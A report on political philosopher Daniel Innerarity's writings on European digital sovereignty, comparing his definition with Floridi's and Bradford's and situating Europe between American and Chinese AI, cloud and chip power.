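# Daniel Innerarity on European digital sovereignty and Europe's place between American and Chinese AI

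## Daniel Innerarity and his writings on Europe's digital position

Daniel Innerarity (Bilbao, 1959) is a Spanish political philosopher who writes on democracy, the European Union and artificial intelligence. Since 2021 he has defended European digital sovereignty, meaning that the Union should protect itself at home and assert its own way of governing digital technology abroad. American companies supply most of the digital services that Europeans use, and American and Chinese laboratories build the strongest AI models. The Union's influence has come mainly from its laws. Innerarity asks what self-government can mean in that position. He has worked for nearly four decades on how democracies cope with problems too complex for any one government.

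### Career and thought

Innerarity took a doctorate in philosophy and continued his studies in Germany, Switzerland and Italy. He is a research professor of Ikerbasque, the Basque foundation for science, at the University of the Basque Country. Ikerbasque's profile, *Daniel Innerarity*, lists him in the constitutional law department and gives his research line as governance in the knowledge society and in the European Union. He also directs the Institute of Democratic Governance (Globernance). He holds the Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university in Florence that European states run jointly, where he is a part-time professor according to EUI's *Daniel Innerarity*. *Daniel Innerarity recibe la Medalla de Oro de Navarra* (2026), from the Basque public broadcaster EITB, credits him with creating the world's first chair of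 that kind.

Some news reports place him at a different university. In July 2026 the Spanish news agency EFE introduced him as a professor at Zaragoza in the interview García González (2026), *Daniel Innerarity*. Zaragoza appointed him to a full professorship in philosophy in September 2009, according to a notice in Spain's official gazette, BOE's *Resolución de 16 de septiembre de 2009, de la Universidad de Zaragoza* (2009), and barcelona.cat's *Retrat de Daniel Innerarity* still listed both universities in May 2020. Full professors at Spain's public universities are civil servants and can keep the rank while they work elsewhere, so the two descriptions probably do not conflict. The biography on his own website, danielinnerarity.es' *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity*, lists only the Basque and Florentine posts.

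Innerarity sets out his general position most fully in *Una teoría de la democracia compleja* (2019), published in English in 2024 as *A Theory of Complex Democracy*. He argues that democracies inherited their basic concepts from simpler, more self-contained societies, and that they harm themselves when they answer complicated problems with simple remedies, such as a strong leader or a panel of experts. He trusts well-designed institutions more than good rulers. According to EITB, he repeated this view when he received the Gold Medal of Navarre in December 2026, saying that institutions provide procedures, limits and counterweights so that a spell of bad government does not do too much damage.

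Innerarity also values democracy for helping societies avoid persistent mistakes, an advantage he thinks is neglected by philosophers, who usually defend democracy as the fair way to decide. Following Spinoza, he argues that a large number of people are unlikely to keep making the same mistake unanimously, and that opposition and free criticism make this even less likely. He made this argument in *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), where he added that the world's problems come more from ignorance than from a lack of leadership.

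Innerarity has written about Europe for at least as long as he has written about AI. He co-edited *The Future of Europe* (2014), on democracy and justice after the euro crisis, and wrote *La democracia en Europa* (2017), a political philosophy of the Union. In 2016 Columbia University Press published his *Governance in the New Global Disorder*, subtitled *Politics for a Post-Sovereign Society*. Yet five years later he was defending sovereignty, at least in its European and digital form, and needed to explain what the word could still mean.

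### Sovereignty, the Union's powers and its digital laws

Sovereignty in the classical sense, which Jean Bodin set out in 1576 and Thomas Hobbes developed in the following century, is supreme authority over a territory. No power within the territory stands above the state, and the state is independent of outside powers.

The European Union, unlike a state, may act only where its member states have given it the power by treaty. It acts alone on customs and trade policy, shares power with the member states over the single market, and can only support their industrial policy. National security stays with each state. The EU can therefore pass one binding law on AI products for 27 countries, but the member states hold most of the public money and all the armies.

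In Brussels, "strategic autonomy" means the ability to act where it matters without needing an outside power's permission or supplies. Villarino Marzo and González de León (2025), in *Soberanía tecnológica, autonomía estratégica... ¿control político?*, recount that the phrase began in security and defence and then spread to foreign policy. León Serrano (2023), in *Soberanía tecnológica*, treats technological sovereignty as one part of strategic autonomy and looks at it mainly through industrial policy.

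The Union tends to use the term "digital sovereignty" defensively. In *Having Your ‘Digital’ Cake and Eating It*, Lucenti (2026) compares two ways the Union presents its digital policy. The language of connectivity favours collaboration and access to markets, while the more recent language of digital sovereignty emphasises European industries, a wider choice of suppliers and less reliance on outside powers. Innerarity goes further, because he also wants to carry a European model abroad.

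The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one of two laws that come up constantly in this debate. It has applied since May 2018 and requires anyone who handles personal data to have a lawful ground, such as consent or a contract. It gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases delete the data others hold about them. It also covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With some exceptions, people also have a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine takes alone and that affect them seriously, which bears directly on Innerarity's later work.

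The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It requires risk management, sound data, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, for instance in hiring, credit or policing, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models.

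### The texts, 2021 to 2024

Innerarity's argument about Europe begins with *European digital sovereignty* (Innerarity, 2021), which the Institute of European Democrats published on 28 May 2021 in its series of strategic research papers. The institute is the political foundation of the European Democratic Party, a centrist party at European level, so the paper is more a proposal for people in politics than a work of academic philosophy. It appeared a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, so Innerarity arrived at his idea of digital sovereignty before the present contest over large AI models began.

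In March 2023, amid alarm over ChatGPT, an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Innerarity (2023) opposed the pause in his next text, *Moratoire artificiel*, a six-page essay for the French review *Esprit*. He thought nobody could enforce it in a world where states compete over technology and the leading companies have no reason to limit themselves. He also argued that it would favour those who already had large models, and that it would stop useful research in medicine or energy unless someone could say which basic research serves which end. Training might also continue in secret, he wrote, which would make a largely open and transparent field opaque. That description of the field was already doubtful, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without saying how it had built the model.

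Only one paragraph of the essay concerns Europe. In it, Innerarity calls the European Union the place where politics regulates AI most effectively and most quickly. The AI Act had been under discussion for almost two years when he wrote, which he attributed to the difficulty of the matter and the number of parties that had to agree, including the industry itself, not to needless delay. Even if the Union passed the law in 2023, he expected another two years before it took effect in the member states. The process has taken longer than that, since the Act was adopted in 2024 and the duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. He illustrates the attitude he recommends with the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship on the open sea because they cannot bring it back to port. On this view, lawmakers have to regulate the technology while it is developing,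 because they will never be able to stop it and start afresh.

In 2023 Innerarity returned to the subject of his 2021 work and reused its title. *European digital sovereignty* (Innerarity, 2023) is a seven-page chapter in *The political economy of Europe's future and identity*, which Annette Bongardt and Francisco Torres edited for the European University Institute. It begins with the expectation, common in the 1990s, that the internet would not be bound to territory and so would escape the authority of states.

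In June 2024 a Brazilian journal, *Revista de Ciências do Estado*, asked him five questions for an issue on the state and sovereignty. Only the last answer in the interview, *Nuevos desafíos en la era cibernética* (Innerarity, 2024), is about digital sovereignty. It mentions the European Union in part of one sentence, alongside China and Russia, as a power with a sophisticated legal framework. Two of the earlier answers are relevant to Europe but don't name it. In one he describes connection as a source of dependence. He says the microchip shortage showed how much industry relied on a few suppliers, and that the countries that make chips now have power over others much as oil producers have had.

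In the other answer, Innerarity describes a dilemma. Technology moves faster than parliaments can deliberate, so decisions drift towards expert committees, courts and industry self-regulation, which are faster but less representative. There are good reasons to speed politics up, but he doubts that the result would still be politics, because free discussion takes time and decisions made without it lose legitimacy and good sense. The Union is more exposed to this problem than most states because it governs technology largely through laws, which usually have to pass a parliament and a council of 27 governments.

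Innerarity also writes regular opinion columns for *El País*, *La Vanguardia* and the Basque papers *El Correo* and *Diario Vasco*. Of the longer pieces, only the 2021 paper and the 2023 chapter are entirely about Europe's digital position. Both are short and came out before the AI Act became law.

### The thesis of the 2025 book

*Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), which won the Eugenio Trías Essay Prize, is Innerarity's main work on AI and deals with democracy in general. He argues in it that a political community cannot hand its decisions to systems that infer what people want from their data. In the interview with UOC, he distinguishes "algorithmic governance" from a "democracy of recommendations". The first is the use of algorithms in public decisions too complex for unaided humans. He thinks it is unstoppable, and in the book he sets conditions and limits for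 it. The second would apply Amazon's method of suggesting purchases to politics, inferring people's "real" wishes from their digital traces so that nobody need ask them. He rejects this because he holds that what citizens want depends on "what they say they want, not on what we infer". Such a system, in his view, replaces the explicit will of a citizen with the implicit will of a consumer. He thinks adding ethical principles to a finished product will not solve this, and he wants explicit human intervention, some of it political, throughout the life of an AI system.

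Innerarity's example of what goes wrong is a Dutch algorithm that mistook an error by migrants who did not know the language well for fraud. He says a human official would have understood at once. He is probably referring to the childcare benefits affair, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. If so, he oversimplifies, because human officials also pursued families for years over small errors. The case shows that opaque decisions can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that people would have decided better.

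Ana Sofía Cardenal, the political scientist who interviewed him for UOC, objected that radio and television shaped opinions long before algorithms did, and that the fully autonomous citizen may never have existed. Innerarity replied that the book is meant as a sedative for a public that swings between inflated hopes and panic. When she asked whether deliberative democracy was also a fiction, he agreed, but said it helps to limit the mere adding up of interests. He admitted that he does not really know how to achieve it. This leaves a gap in his thesis, because if platforms shape what people say they want, it is not obvious why their words should count for more than their data. The best answer available to him is that citizens can be asked to defend a stated wish and can take it back after hearing the other side, whereas nobody can argue in that way with a wish that a system has inferred without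 telling the person.

Some of what Innerarity says about the abilities of machines is out of date. He told UOC that they lack common sense and need everything spelled out, and he told García González in July 2026 that a machine needs a massive amount of explicit information to understand a joke. Current language models explain jokes and work from vague instructions, filling in much of the context. This does not undermine his political thesis, which does not depend on these limitations. Even a system that predicted every vote correctly would not give anyone the chance to vote or to hold the winners to account afterwards.

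## What he means by European digital sovereignty

Innerarity's case for European digital sovereignty starts from the failed 1990s prediction that the internet would not be bound by territory or the state. In the 2023 chapter, he notes that the prospect of this "deterritorialisation" thrilled some people and worried others. He thinks John Perry Barlow's "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" expressed the idea best.

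### The argument step by step

Barlow, an American writer, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He presented his declaration in Davos on 8 February 1996 in response to the new US Telecommunications Act, according to Telos, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and announced that the people of cyberspace were writing their own social contract. He was claiming authority for users, who would govern themselves in a world that was everywhere and nowhere, rather than rejecting it altogether. One part of the Act made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online. A national court, the US Supreme Court, freed users from that restriction when it struck that part down in 1997.

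In his 2024 interview, Innerarity recalls that prestigious academics expected information technology to replace political hierarchies with networks governed by expert knowledge rather than interests. Sovereignty seemed obsolete. In *Internet y la ilusión de la universalidad democrática*, he argues that the internet also fell well short of hopes that it would spread democracy, end secrecy and dissolve structures of power.

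Innerarity then argues in the 2021 paper that digitalisation is not opposed to territory, the logic of states, or the defence of the Union's interests. Territory matters partly for physical reasons, since data travel through cables that come ashore somewhere, and they sit on servers in buildings that need electricity and planning permission. On states, he gives examples in the interview: China built a firewall that inspects communications and blocks domains, Russia put up what some call a digital iron curtain, and the Union passed laws.

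These examples show that states can bring much of the internet under their authority, but not that they should, since the Chinese firewall is as good an example as the GDPR. So far Innerarity has only answered an objection to digital sovereignty, and he still needs to give a reason for wanting it.

His reason is that digital space has become a battlefield between countries "and, above all, different models". The emphasis on models matters because, if only countries were competing, each could protect itself and leave the others alone. But models spread through digital services. The people who design a service decide who may collect data, who may see it and who can appeal, and customers elsewhere get those decisions with it. The European model of digitalisation could therefore lose ground inside Europe without any foreign government attacking it. Innerarity does not spell this out when he summarises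 the paper, but without something like it he would have no reason to look beyond Europe's borders.

Innerarity concludes that "digital sovereignty" should mean both protection inside the Union, which he calls *ad intra*, and the capacity to assert the European model globally. This is a proposal about how to understand the term, so it isn't refuted if Bodin meant something else by sovereignty, but one can ask whether it helps to sort real cases. In 2020 the European Parliament's research service had already described digital sovereignty as a mixture of protective mechanisms and offensive tools for promoting innovation. Innerarity's outward half is instead about how a society governs technology, and Europe could in principle assert its model of governance without having a single large technology company.

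In the 2024 interview he also warns against nostalgia for the open internet, which he says was never free of domination. In his account, its market rules favoured American interests and weakened poorer countries, and American companies led the technology while the United States sought to set the industrial standards. He compares digitalisation to global institutions, which reflect how unequally power was distributed when they were founded. Chinese scholars had reached a similar view earlier. Pierucci (2025) traces the term "network sovereignty" to Chinese debates around the turn of the century, when it expressed resistance to American digital power. Innerarity accepts that governments in Beijing, Moscow and Brussels now use the same vocabulary. He says they all want authority over digital processes and distrust leaving them uncontrolled, but they have very different relations between state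 and citizen in mind, with different consequences for democracy.

### What changed between 2021 and 2023

In the 2021 paper, Innerarity addresses the apparent mismatch between sovereignty and a global technology, then moves quickly to his proposal. In the 2023 chapter, he goes further back, to Barlow and the old dispute over which level of government should regulate the internet. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and the editors, Bongardt and Torres (2023), placed the chapter in their book's section on external relations and security, right after one on Russia's war.

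In their introduction, the editors write that the EU's model of society "requires establishing EU values to a global level". This is stronger than Innerarity's 2021 proposal, which was for a capacity to assert a model of digital technology, not the values of a whole society, and which left open whether the Union would use that capacity. The stronger wording is the editors' own and matches their view that Europe's economic and social model can prosper only if the Union exports its key values, through trade agreements, the Brussels effect (the spread of EU rules through the size of its market) or other means. Their one-line summary is not enough evidence to attribute that view to Innerarity.

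### Self-sufficiency, data localisation and control

In the interview, Innerarity asks how to solve the problems of excessive connection without endangering the enormous advantages of an interconnected world, which suggests that he does not want autarky. His definition of digital sovereignty does not mention who manufactures what, though people often take the term to mean that Europe should make everything itself. The proposal closest to that view is EuroStack, which Oliver Llorente (2025), in *El reto de la soberanía tecnológica*, describes as an industrial policy for building Europe's own digital infrastructure and services, inspired by India's public digital infrastructure.

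European governments also reject isolation, at least in their official statements. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) defines the term as the ability to act autonomously and choose one's own solutions while working with partners abroad. *Beyond sovereignty as authority*, a paper on European policies, describes digital sovereignty as an economic, social and geopolitical project rather than an attempt at self-sufficiency.

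Data localisation is a narrower idea: a legal duty to keep data on servers inside a territory, as Russia has required for its citizens' personal data since 2015. By contrast, a 2018 EU regulation forbids member states to demand local storage of non-personal data unless public security justifies it, and the GDPR lets personal data leave the Union if it remains adequately protected. Innerarity's claim that digitalisation has a territory does not commit him to localisation, because territory can matter by determining which courts and parliaments have jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored.

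The closest philosophical comparison is with Luciano Floridi's 2020 article *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty*. Floridi defines digital sovereignty as control over data, software, hardware, standards, services, infrastructure and processes such as cloud computing. He uses "control" to mean the ability to influence something and how it develops, and to check and correct it when it deviates. Such control comes in degrees, and people or states can pool or transfer it.

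Floridi's best example comes from the pandemic. In June 2020 the British government abandoned a centralised contact-tracing app and accepted that its replacement would have to work with the system that Apple and Google supported. Germany and Italy had already accepted this. An Apple director told a webinar that the two companies could switch the system off region by region when it was no longer needed. The companies therefore controlled a tool for public health, which was the responsibility of elected governments. Floridi thinks companies set the speed and nature of technological change, but states can still set its direction through law, taxes and public purchasing.

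Floridi lists things and asks who controls each of them, while Innerarity asks whether a political community's way of governing technology can survive at home and have influence abroad. Floridi's version is easier to apply because one can go down the list. But a government could control every item and still give its citizens no say, a problem Innerarity cares about. Floridi deals with this separately, by requiring that digital sovereignty draw its legitimacy from the people, but he has no counterpart to Innerarity's concern with influence abroad.

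### A worked example: hospital records in Frankfurt

Suppose a public hospital in Spain keeps its patients' records in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American company. Neither Innerarity nor Floridi discusses such a case, so what follows is this report's own application of their definitions.

Keeping the records inside the Union meets the standard of data localisation, but American law can still reach them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can compel a US company to produce data it stores anywhere in the world, including Frankfurt, as the business site MoreThanDigital explains in *Digital Sovereignty Economics and the Infrastructure Dependency Trap*. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order. The GDPR does not recognise such a foreign order by itself unless it is based on an international agreement. The company could therefore face two contradictory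 legal duties, and the location of the server would not settle which one it obeyed.

The hospital fails a test of self-sufficiency. Moving to a European operator would remove the most direct American hold on its records, but the new operator's servers would probably still run on processors that American companies designed and a Taiwanese company made. If sovereignty required independence at every layer of the technology, hardly any hospital in the world would have it.

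On Floridi's account, the answer is a matter of degree. The hospital decides what goes into a record and which doctors may open it. The company controls the machines, the updates and whether the service keeps running. European lawmakers set the conditions under which the company operates, and the American government has legal power over the company itself. The hospital can gain more control by encrypting the records and keeping the keys, since the company could then hand over only unreadable text. This helps less when the company's own software has to read the records, for instance to search them or run an AI model on them. Encryption also doesn't stop the company from cutting off the service.

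The inward half of Innerarity's definition mainly concerns whether European law protects the patients in practice. They should be able to find out who has seen their records, complain to an authority that can fine the company, and vote for people who can change the rules. The Union has some power to protect them. In July 2020, as Floridi recounts, its Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American law did not protect Europeans well enough against surveillance. A successor arrangement followed in 2023. But the definition leaves open how much dependence is compatible with protection. Even a hospital with excellent legal rights is in a weak position if the service stops and it has no second copy of its records.

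The outward half of Innerarity's definition would apply if the company gave hospitals in, say, Brazil the same safeguards it must give the Spanish one, or if Brazil wrote similar safeguards into its own law. Either would count as a success for the European model, but the Spanish hospital would still depend on the company just as much. Europe could therefore do well on the outward half of the definition while remaining exposed on the inward half.

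### Objections

Brazil also illustrates the most obvious difficulty with the definition. Sovereignty in the classical sense is authority, and the Union has none in Brazil. If Brazilian lawmakers copy a European rule because they like it, the Union has influenced them, but it seems wrong to say it has exercised sovereignty.

The best reply available to Innerarity has to be reconstructed from two sources. *The Treachery of Images in the Digital Sovereignty Debate* (Ruohonen, 2020) returns to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, the conventional origin of territorial sovereignty, and argues that its lesson has more to do with a state's capacity to govern. Innerarity observes in his interview that whoever leads a technology tends to set its standards. A Union that only defended itself would therefore have to govern with tools that others had designed for their own purposes. To govern itself well, it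 needs some say in the standards that other countries use.

This makes a good case that Europe needs influence abroad to be sovereign at home, but it doesn't show that such influence is itself a form of sovereignty. Innerarity could stop calling it sovereignty and keep nearly all of his argument.

Innerarity criticises the United States for setting standards that suited its own interests, but a Europe that asserts its model globally might do the same to others. He offers the beginnings of an answer in the interview, where he describes the fragmentation of digital space as an attempt to distribute power more evenly. Bria (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, develops that idea further. She wants Europe to combine EuroStack with close cooperation with countries of the Global South, and to treat AI, data and computing power as global public goods. Under her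 proposal, Europe's partners would help shape the model, while Innerarity's word "assert" leaves open whether they would.

It is also unclear who holds the sovereignty. Spain runs the hypothetical hospital, Germany polices the building, the Union writes the data law, and the records are about patients' lives. The Berlin Declaration refers to "the EU and its Member States" but doesn't divide sovereignty between them. Innerarity's definition doesn't specify a holder, though the word "European" and his reference to the Union's interests suggest that he means the Union.

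Floridi points out that Europeans already divide sovereignty by subject, since taxation remains mostly national while the euro is common. He thinks digital sovereignty should probably also work at both the national and European levels, with the Union taking the lead where it can act more effectively, as it has on data protection. If each state claimed digital sovereignty for itself, states could end up protecting national champions and trying to clone foreign successes. Floridi calls this "digital sovereignism" and thinks Europe should resist it.

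Legitimacy remains a problem, because voters mostly give their mandate to national governments. Floridi compares three arrangements. In a confederation, each people legitimises only its own state, and any state can leave. In a federation, the people legitimise every level directly. In the mixed network he prefers, citizens legitimise their states and the states legitimise the Union in some areas, possibly with legitimacy also flowing back. He thinks no sovereignty is lost when citizens delegate it this way, because he sees it as a relation of control that several bodies can share rather than a possession that one of them must give up.

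Innerarity could adopt most of this, and it would fit his distrust of simple answers to complex problems. In the interview, he himself distinguishes European digital sovereignty from the Chinese and Russian kinds by the relation between state and citizen. If that is the test, it matters less whether a power is held in Madrid or Brussels than whether the people subject to it can contest how officials use it. This conclusion extends his remark, and he does not draw it in the interview.

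Some also suspect that the term is mainly a slogan. Pohle, Nanni and Santaniello (2025), in *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty*, call for critical reflection on its origins, objectives and associated practices. Politicians' statements give reason for such reflection. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* recalls that Emmanuel Macron demanded European sovereignty "in every sector, for every innovation" in 2020, and that Olaf Scholz called for stronger digital sovereignty two years later. In September 2026, an El Español columnist reported in *¿Existe de verdad la 'soberanía digital'?* (2026) asking dozens of specialists what the term meant without getting a common definition. Two months later, another El Español column, *La soberanía digital* (2026), complained that Brussels venerates the idea but nobody wants to pay for it.

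Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), in *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty*, point out that uncertainty about what digital sovereignty means makes it hard to assess whether the Union's policy has succeeded. At a discussion in May 2026, which Digital Watch summarises in *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026), several speakers preferred "strategic autonomy" because "sovereignty" sounded exclusionary or too centred on the nation. Others defended "sovereignty", arguing that the issue is democratic self-determination.

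That defence would suit Innerarity, although he does not make it in these words. A company or an army can have strategic autonomy, whereas sovereignty raises the question of who may decide and on whose behalf. He answers the charge of vagueness with the definition and a warning that governments use the same term for very different things. The definition does rule out some uses, since a government that shielded its market but left its citizens powerless could not claim to be asserting the European model.

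Innerarity's definition includes no measure of success and no priorities for spending, so it does not settle whether to spend money on chips, data centres or inspectors to enforce the GDPR. The European Commission faces those choices in its 2026 Technological Sovereignty Package, which, as Verhulst and Otero describe it, treats digital infrastructure as a strategic asset and includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act.

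## Europe between the American and Chinese models of AI

In 2021 Innerarity wrote of a contest between "different models", but his summary of the paper names only the European one. The familiar three-way scheme comes from *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese state-driven and the European rights-driven. In her account, companies in the United States make most of the decisions with little government interference, the Chinese state steers technology towards growth and political control, and European legislators limit both companies and governments in the name of people's rights.

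Innerarity's remarks on the subject appear in a book, an essay and several interviews, and they do not follow Bradford's classification. In the introduction to *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), he writes that the central question of twentieth-century politics was how much to leave to the state and how much to the market. He thinks the great question now is how far algorithmic procedures should govern people's lives, and how to reconcile them with self-government. Bradford's American and Chinese models are near opposites on the older question, but they can fail in the same way on the newer one, because both companies and ministries can take decisions away from the people affected.

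### The American model and the people behind the machines

Innerarity's clearest example of a private company deciding for the public is the search engine. A search engine that was transparent and discriminated against nobody would be beyond reproach by the usual ethical codes, he writes in the book, yet one firm would still control much of the public's access to information. Although the firm can say that its users chose it, they were choosing a product, and nobody asked them whether one company should have that control.

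In April 2025 he went further, telling Silverio (2025) in an interview for the Spanish magazine *Ethic* that people such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel promote the idea that the world's great problems cannot be solved within democratic values and procedures. He calls this post-democratic technosolutionism. Thiel himself wrote something close to this in a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, where he said he no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible. Innerarity concedes that democracies struggle with climate change and economic inequality, but he denies that doing without time, people and debate is a solution. He regards technological accelerationism, the push to develop technology as fast as possible and let society adapt afterwards, as a threat to the democratic tradition. He says the old debate between right and left has become one between haste and deliberation.

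This is hard to reconcile with his opposition to the six-month pause proposed in 2023. In the book he repeats that delaying more intelligent systems is also dangerous, and he sums up his position by saying that a moratorium slows development too much and ethics slows it too little. The two views are consistent if researchers may work as fast as they like while public decisions about the use of AI still go through public debate. But a product's release can decide much about how AI is used before any debate begins. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of those rules after millions of people had started using ChatGPT.

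Musk and Thiel are a narrow basis for judging the United States. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. American courts and states still constrain technology companies, sometimes severely. Innerarity's criticism of this well-funded ideology is sound, but he does not claim that it describes the whole American order.

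Innerarity told García González of EFE in July 2026 that he fears the humans behind the machines more than the machines. He also objected to the word "artificial" because it suggests something immaterial with no people in it, when AI depends on many people and much manual labour that is hard to control. In his earlier *Esprit* essay, he had named Musk as one of the people who worried him. Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause although, as Innerarity noted, he had dismantled the ethics committees in his own companies. Innerarity found it frightening that some of the signatories might one day direct AI.

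If the danger of AI lies in the people behind it, the remedy is to hold them accountable, which is a familiar task for democratic institutions. Many AI safety researchers would dispute Innerarity's view that these people are more dangerous than the machines, since a system that its own makers cannot control would be dangerous whoever owned it. His fear also applies well beyond California, including to the officials behind AI in Beijing and Brussels.

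### The appeal of China

Innerarity says little about how China governs AI. Since August 2023 its rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. What interests him more is that the Chinese way of governing has begun to attract people in democracies. In the UOC interview he said he had been surprised to meet well-educated democrats who were starting to think that the Chinese model is "not so bad after all". His answer can be laid out in five steps:

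1. People can accept a government because of how it reaches its decisions or because of what those decisions achieve, and a democracy needs both kinds of legitimacy.
2. There is enormous pressure to make results the only criterion.
3. Anyone who counts only results has no objection in principle to a government that nobody elected.
4. Democracies are failing on urgent, long-standing problems such as climate change and inequality.
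5. They will therefore lose ground to people willing to throw everything else overboard for results, unless scholars make a more attractive case for procedures and the political system performs better.

Innerarity does not state the third step in the interview, but the argument needs it. On the last step, he insists that academics should not be solely responsible for repairing a system that does not produce results.

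Innerarity's examples don't clearly favor China. China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, though in the first half of 2025 it also installed more solar power than all other countries combined. Income is distributed less equally in China than in Europe. China's own statistics office puts the country's Gini coefficient, on which 0 means that everyone has the same income, at around 0.46, against about 0.3 for the European Union. Those educated democrats may be comparing Europe's failures with China's railways and factories. This doesn't show that democracy performs better, but anyone who judges political systems only by results still has to specify which results matter.

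A government can be judged on growth, clean air, privacy or the freedom to complain, and how to rank these is itself a political question. If officials choose how they are judged, their success proves little. This is probably the best argument for democratic procedures, and Innerarity comes near it when he calls democracy a "fragile, contestable and improvable guarantee" of reaching an outcome that everyone accepts.

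Innerarity also defends procedures on the grounds that opposition and free criticism make it harder to persist in a mistake. China's zero-Covid policy fits this well, since the government kept it long after most countries had eased their restrictions, then dropped it suddenly in December 2022 after street protests. But this defence depends on the long-run results of procedures, so it would fail if an unelected government turned out to correct its errors faster. Innerarity told UOC that he is "not an unconditional supporter of epistemic democracy", the view that democracy is justified because it tends to find better answers. His case therefore also depends on the claim that people are entitled to a say in what governs them, even when someone else could decide equally well.

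The argument is especially uncomfortable for the Union, because if Europe wants to answer China by pointing to its procedures, it has to defend some of the least popular procedures in democratic politics. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued in the 1990s that the Union draws its legitimacy mainly from solving people's problems, because its connection to their votes is weak. A voter who dislikes the AI Act, for example, cannot easily remove the people responsible for it.

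### The European model

In the book, Innerarity repeats his earlier praise of the Union as a regulator and his defence of the time it took over the AI Act. On this view, legislators decide, and their right to do so comes from a procedure in which those affected can speak. This procedure slows Europeans down. He also considers binding global rules unimaginable while states compete over technology, so the European model cannot rely on a global treaty to spread.

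It is less clear who "the people" are in this model. Innerarity told Silverio that it is anachronistic to think sovereignty ends with the state, because decisions now affect people across borders and in future generations. He also objects to inferring citizens' wishes from their data, which rules out letting data stand in for the public, whether a company or a ministry holds it. But this objection doesn't settle who should vote on what.

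The book's history of computing also makes it harder to draw a simple contrast between a Europe that protects rights and a China that governs by calculation. Following the historian Jon Agar, Innerarity traces the computer to public administration. He dates the mechanisation of government to the late eighteenth century, when British officials began to gather and process information from around the world to run an empire. Between 1820 and 1840, states counted and classified so much that the philosopher Ian Hacking called it an avalanche of printed numbers. European governments have been collecting data on their subjects for two hundred years. Citizens' ability to respond, such as by demanding reasons, appealing or voting out a government, could set Europe apart.

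### What Europe depends on

The case for a distinct European place looked stronger in 2020. *Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (Hobbs, 2020), a collection published that July by the European Council on Foreign Relations, reported that democratic governments found the European model an increasingly attractive alternative to the American and Chinese approaches, but also warned that regulatory power would not be enough. In October 2026, a Euronews headline described the United States and China as leaders of AI blocs and Europe as looking for its place (*EE.UU. y China lideran bloques de IA y Europa busca su lugar*, 2026).

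One of these blocs is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 and whose members cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and computing power for AI. IE University describes it as organising AI around preferred partners and excluded rivals. Finland, Greece and Sweden have signed. The European Union attended the launch but has not joined, so only some of its member states belong to the bloc.

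Europe's dependence on the United States is most visible in cloud computing, the storage and processing that customers rent in other companies' data centres. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, found in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European market. European providers had 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. The European Union set a goal of producing 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030. In April 2025 its Court of Auditors called that very unlikely and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7 per cent, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

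Other countries depend on Europe for at least one technology, the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Yet the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China after American pressure, so the Dutch were not free to decide alone how to use a technology that others need.

The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, shows what dependence can mean for one person. On 20 August 2025 the United States sanctioned him for helping to authorise an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Guillou told *Le Monde* that November that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are also American. Guillou said that even some banks outside the United States close the accounts of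 people under sanctions, and he compared his life to the 1990s.

Guillou was a European citizen working in Europe for a court that every EU country had joined, and he had broken no European law. The companies had stopped serving him but had not misused his data, so the GDPR did not help him. In October 2025 *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

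Europeans have used the same kind of power. The foreign-policy journal IP Quarterly cites Russia's suspension from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, as proof that supposedly neutral infrastructure can become a weapon. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, and in March 2022 it cut off several Russian banks because EU law required it to.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

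Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the best such models are now Chinese. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a congressional report of 20 November on their spread in the United States. The Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs consider the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want them kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

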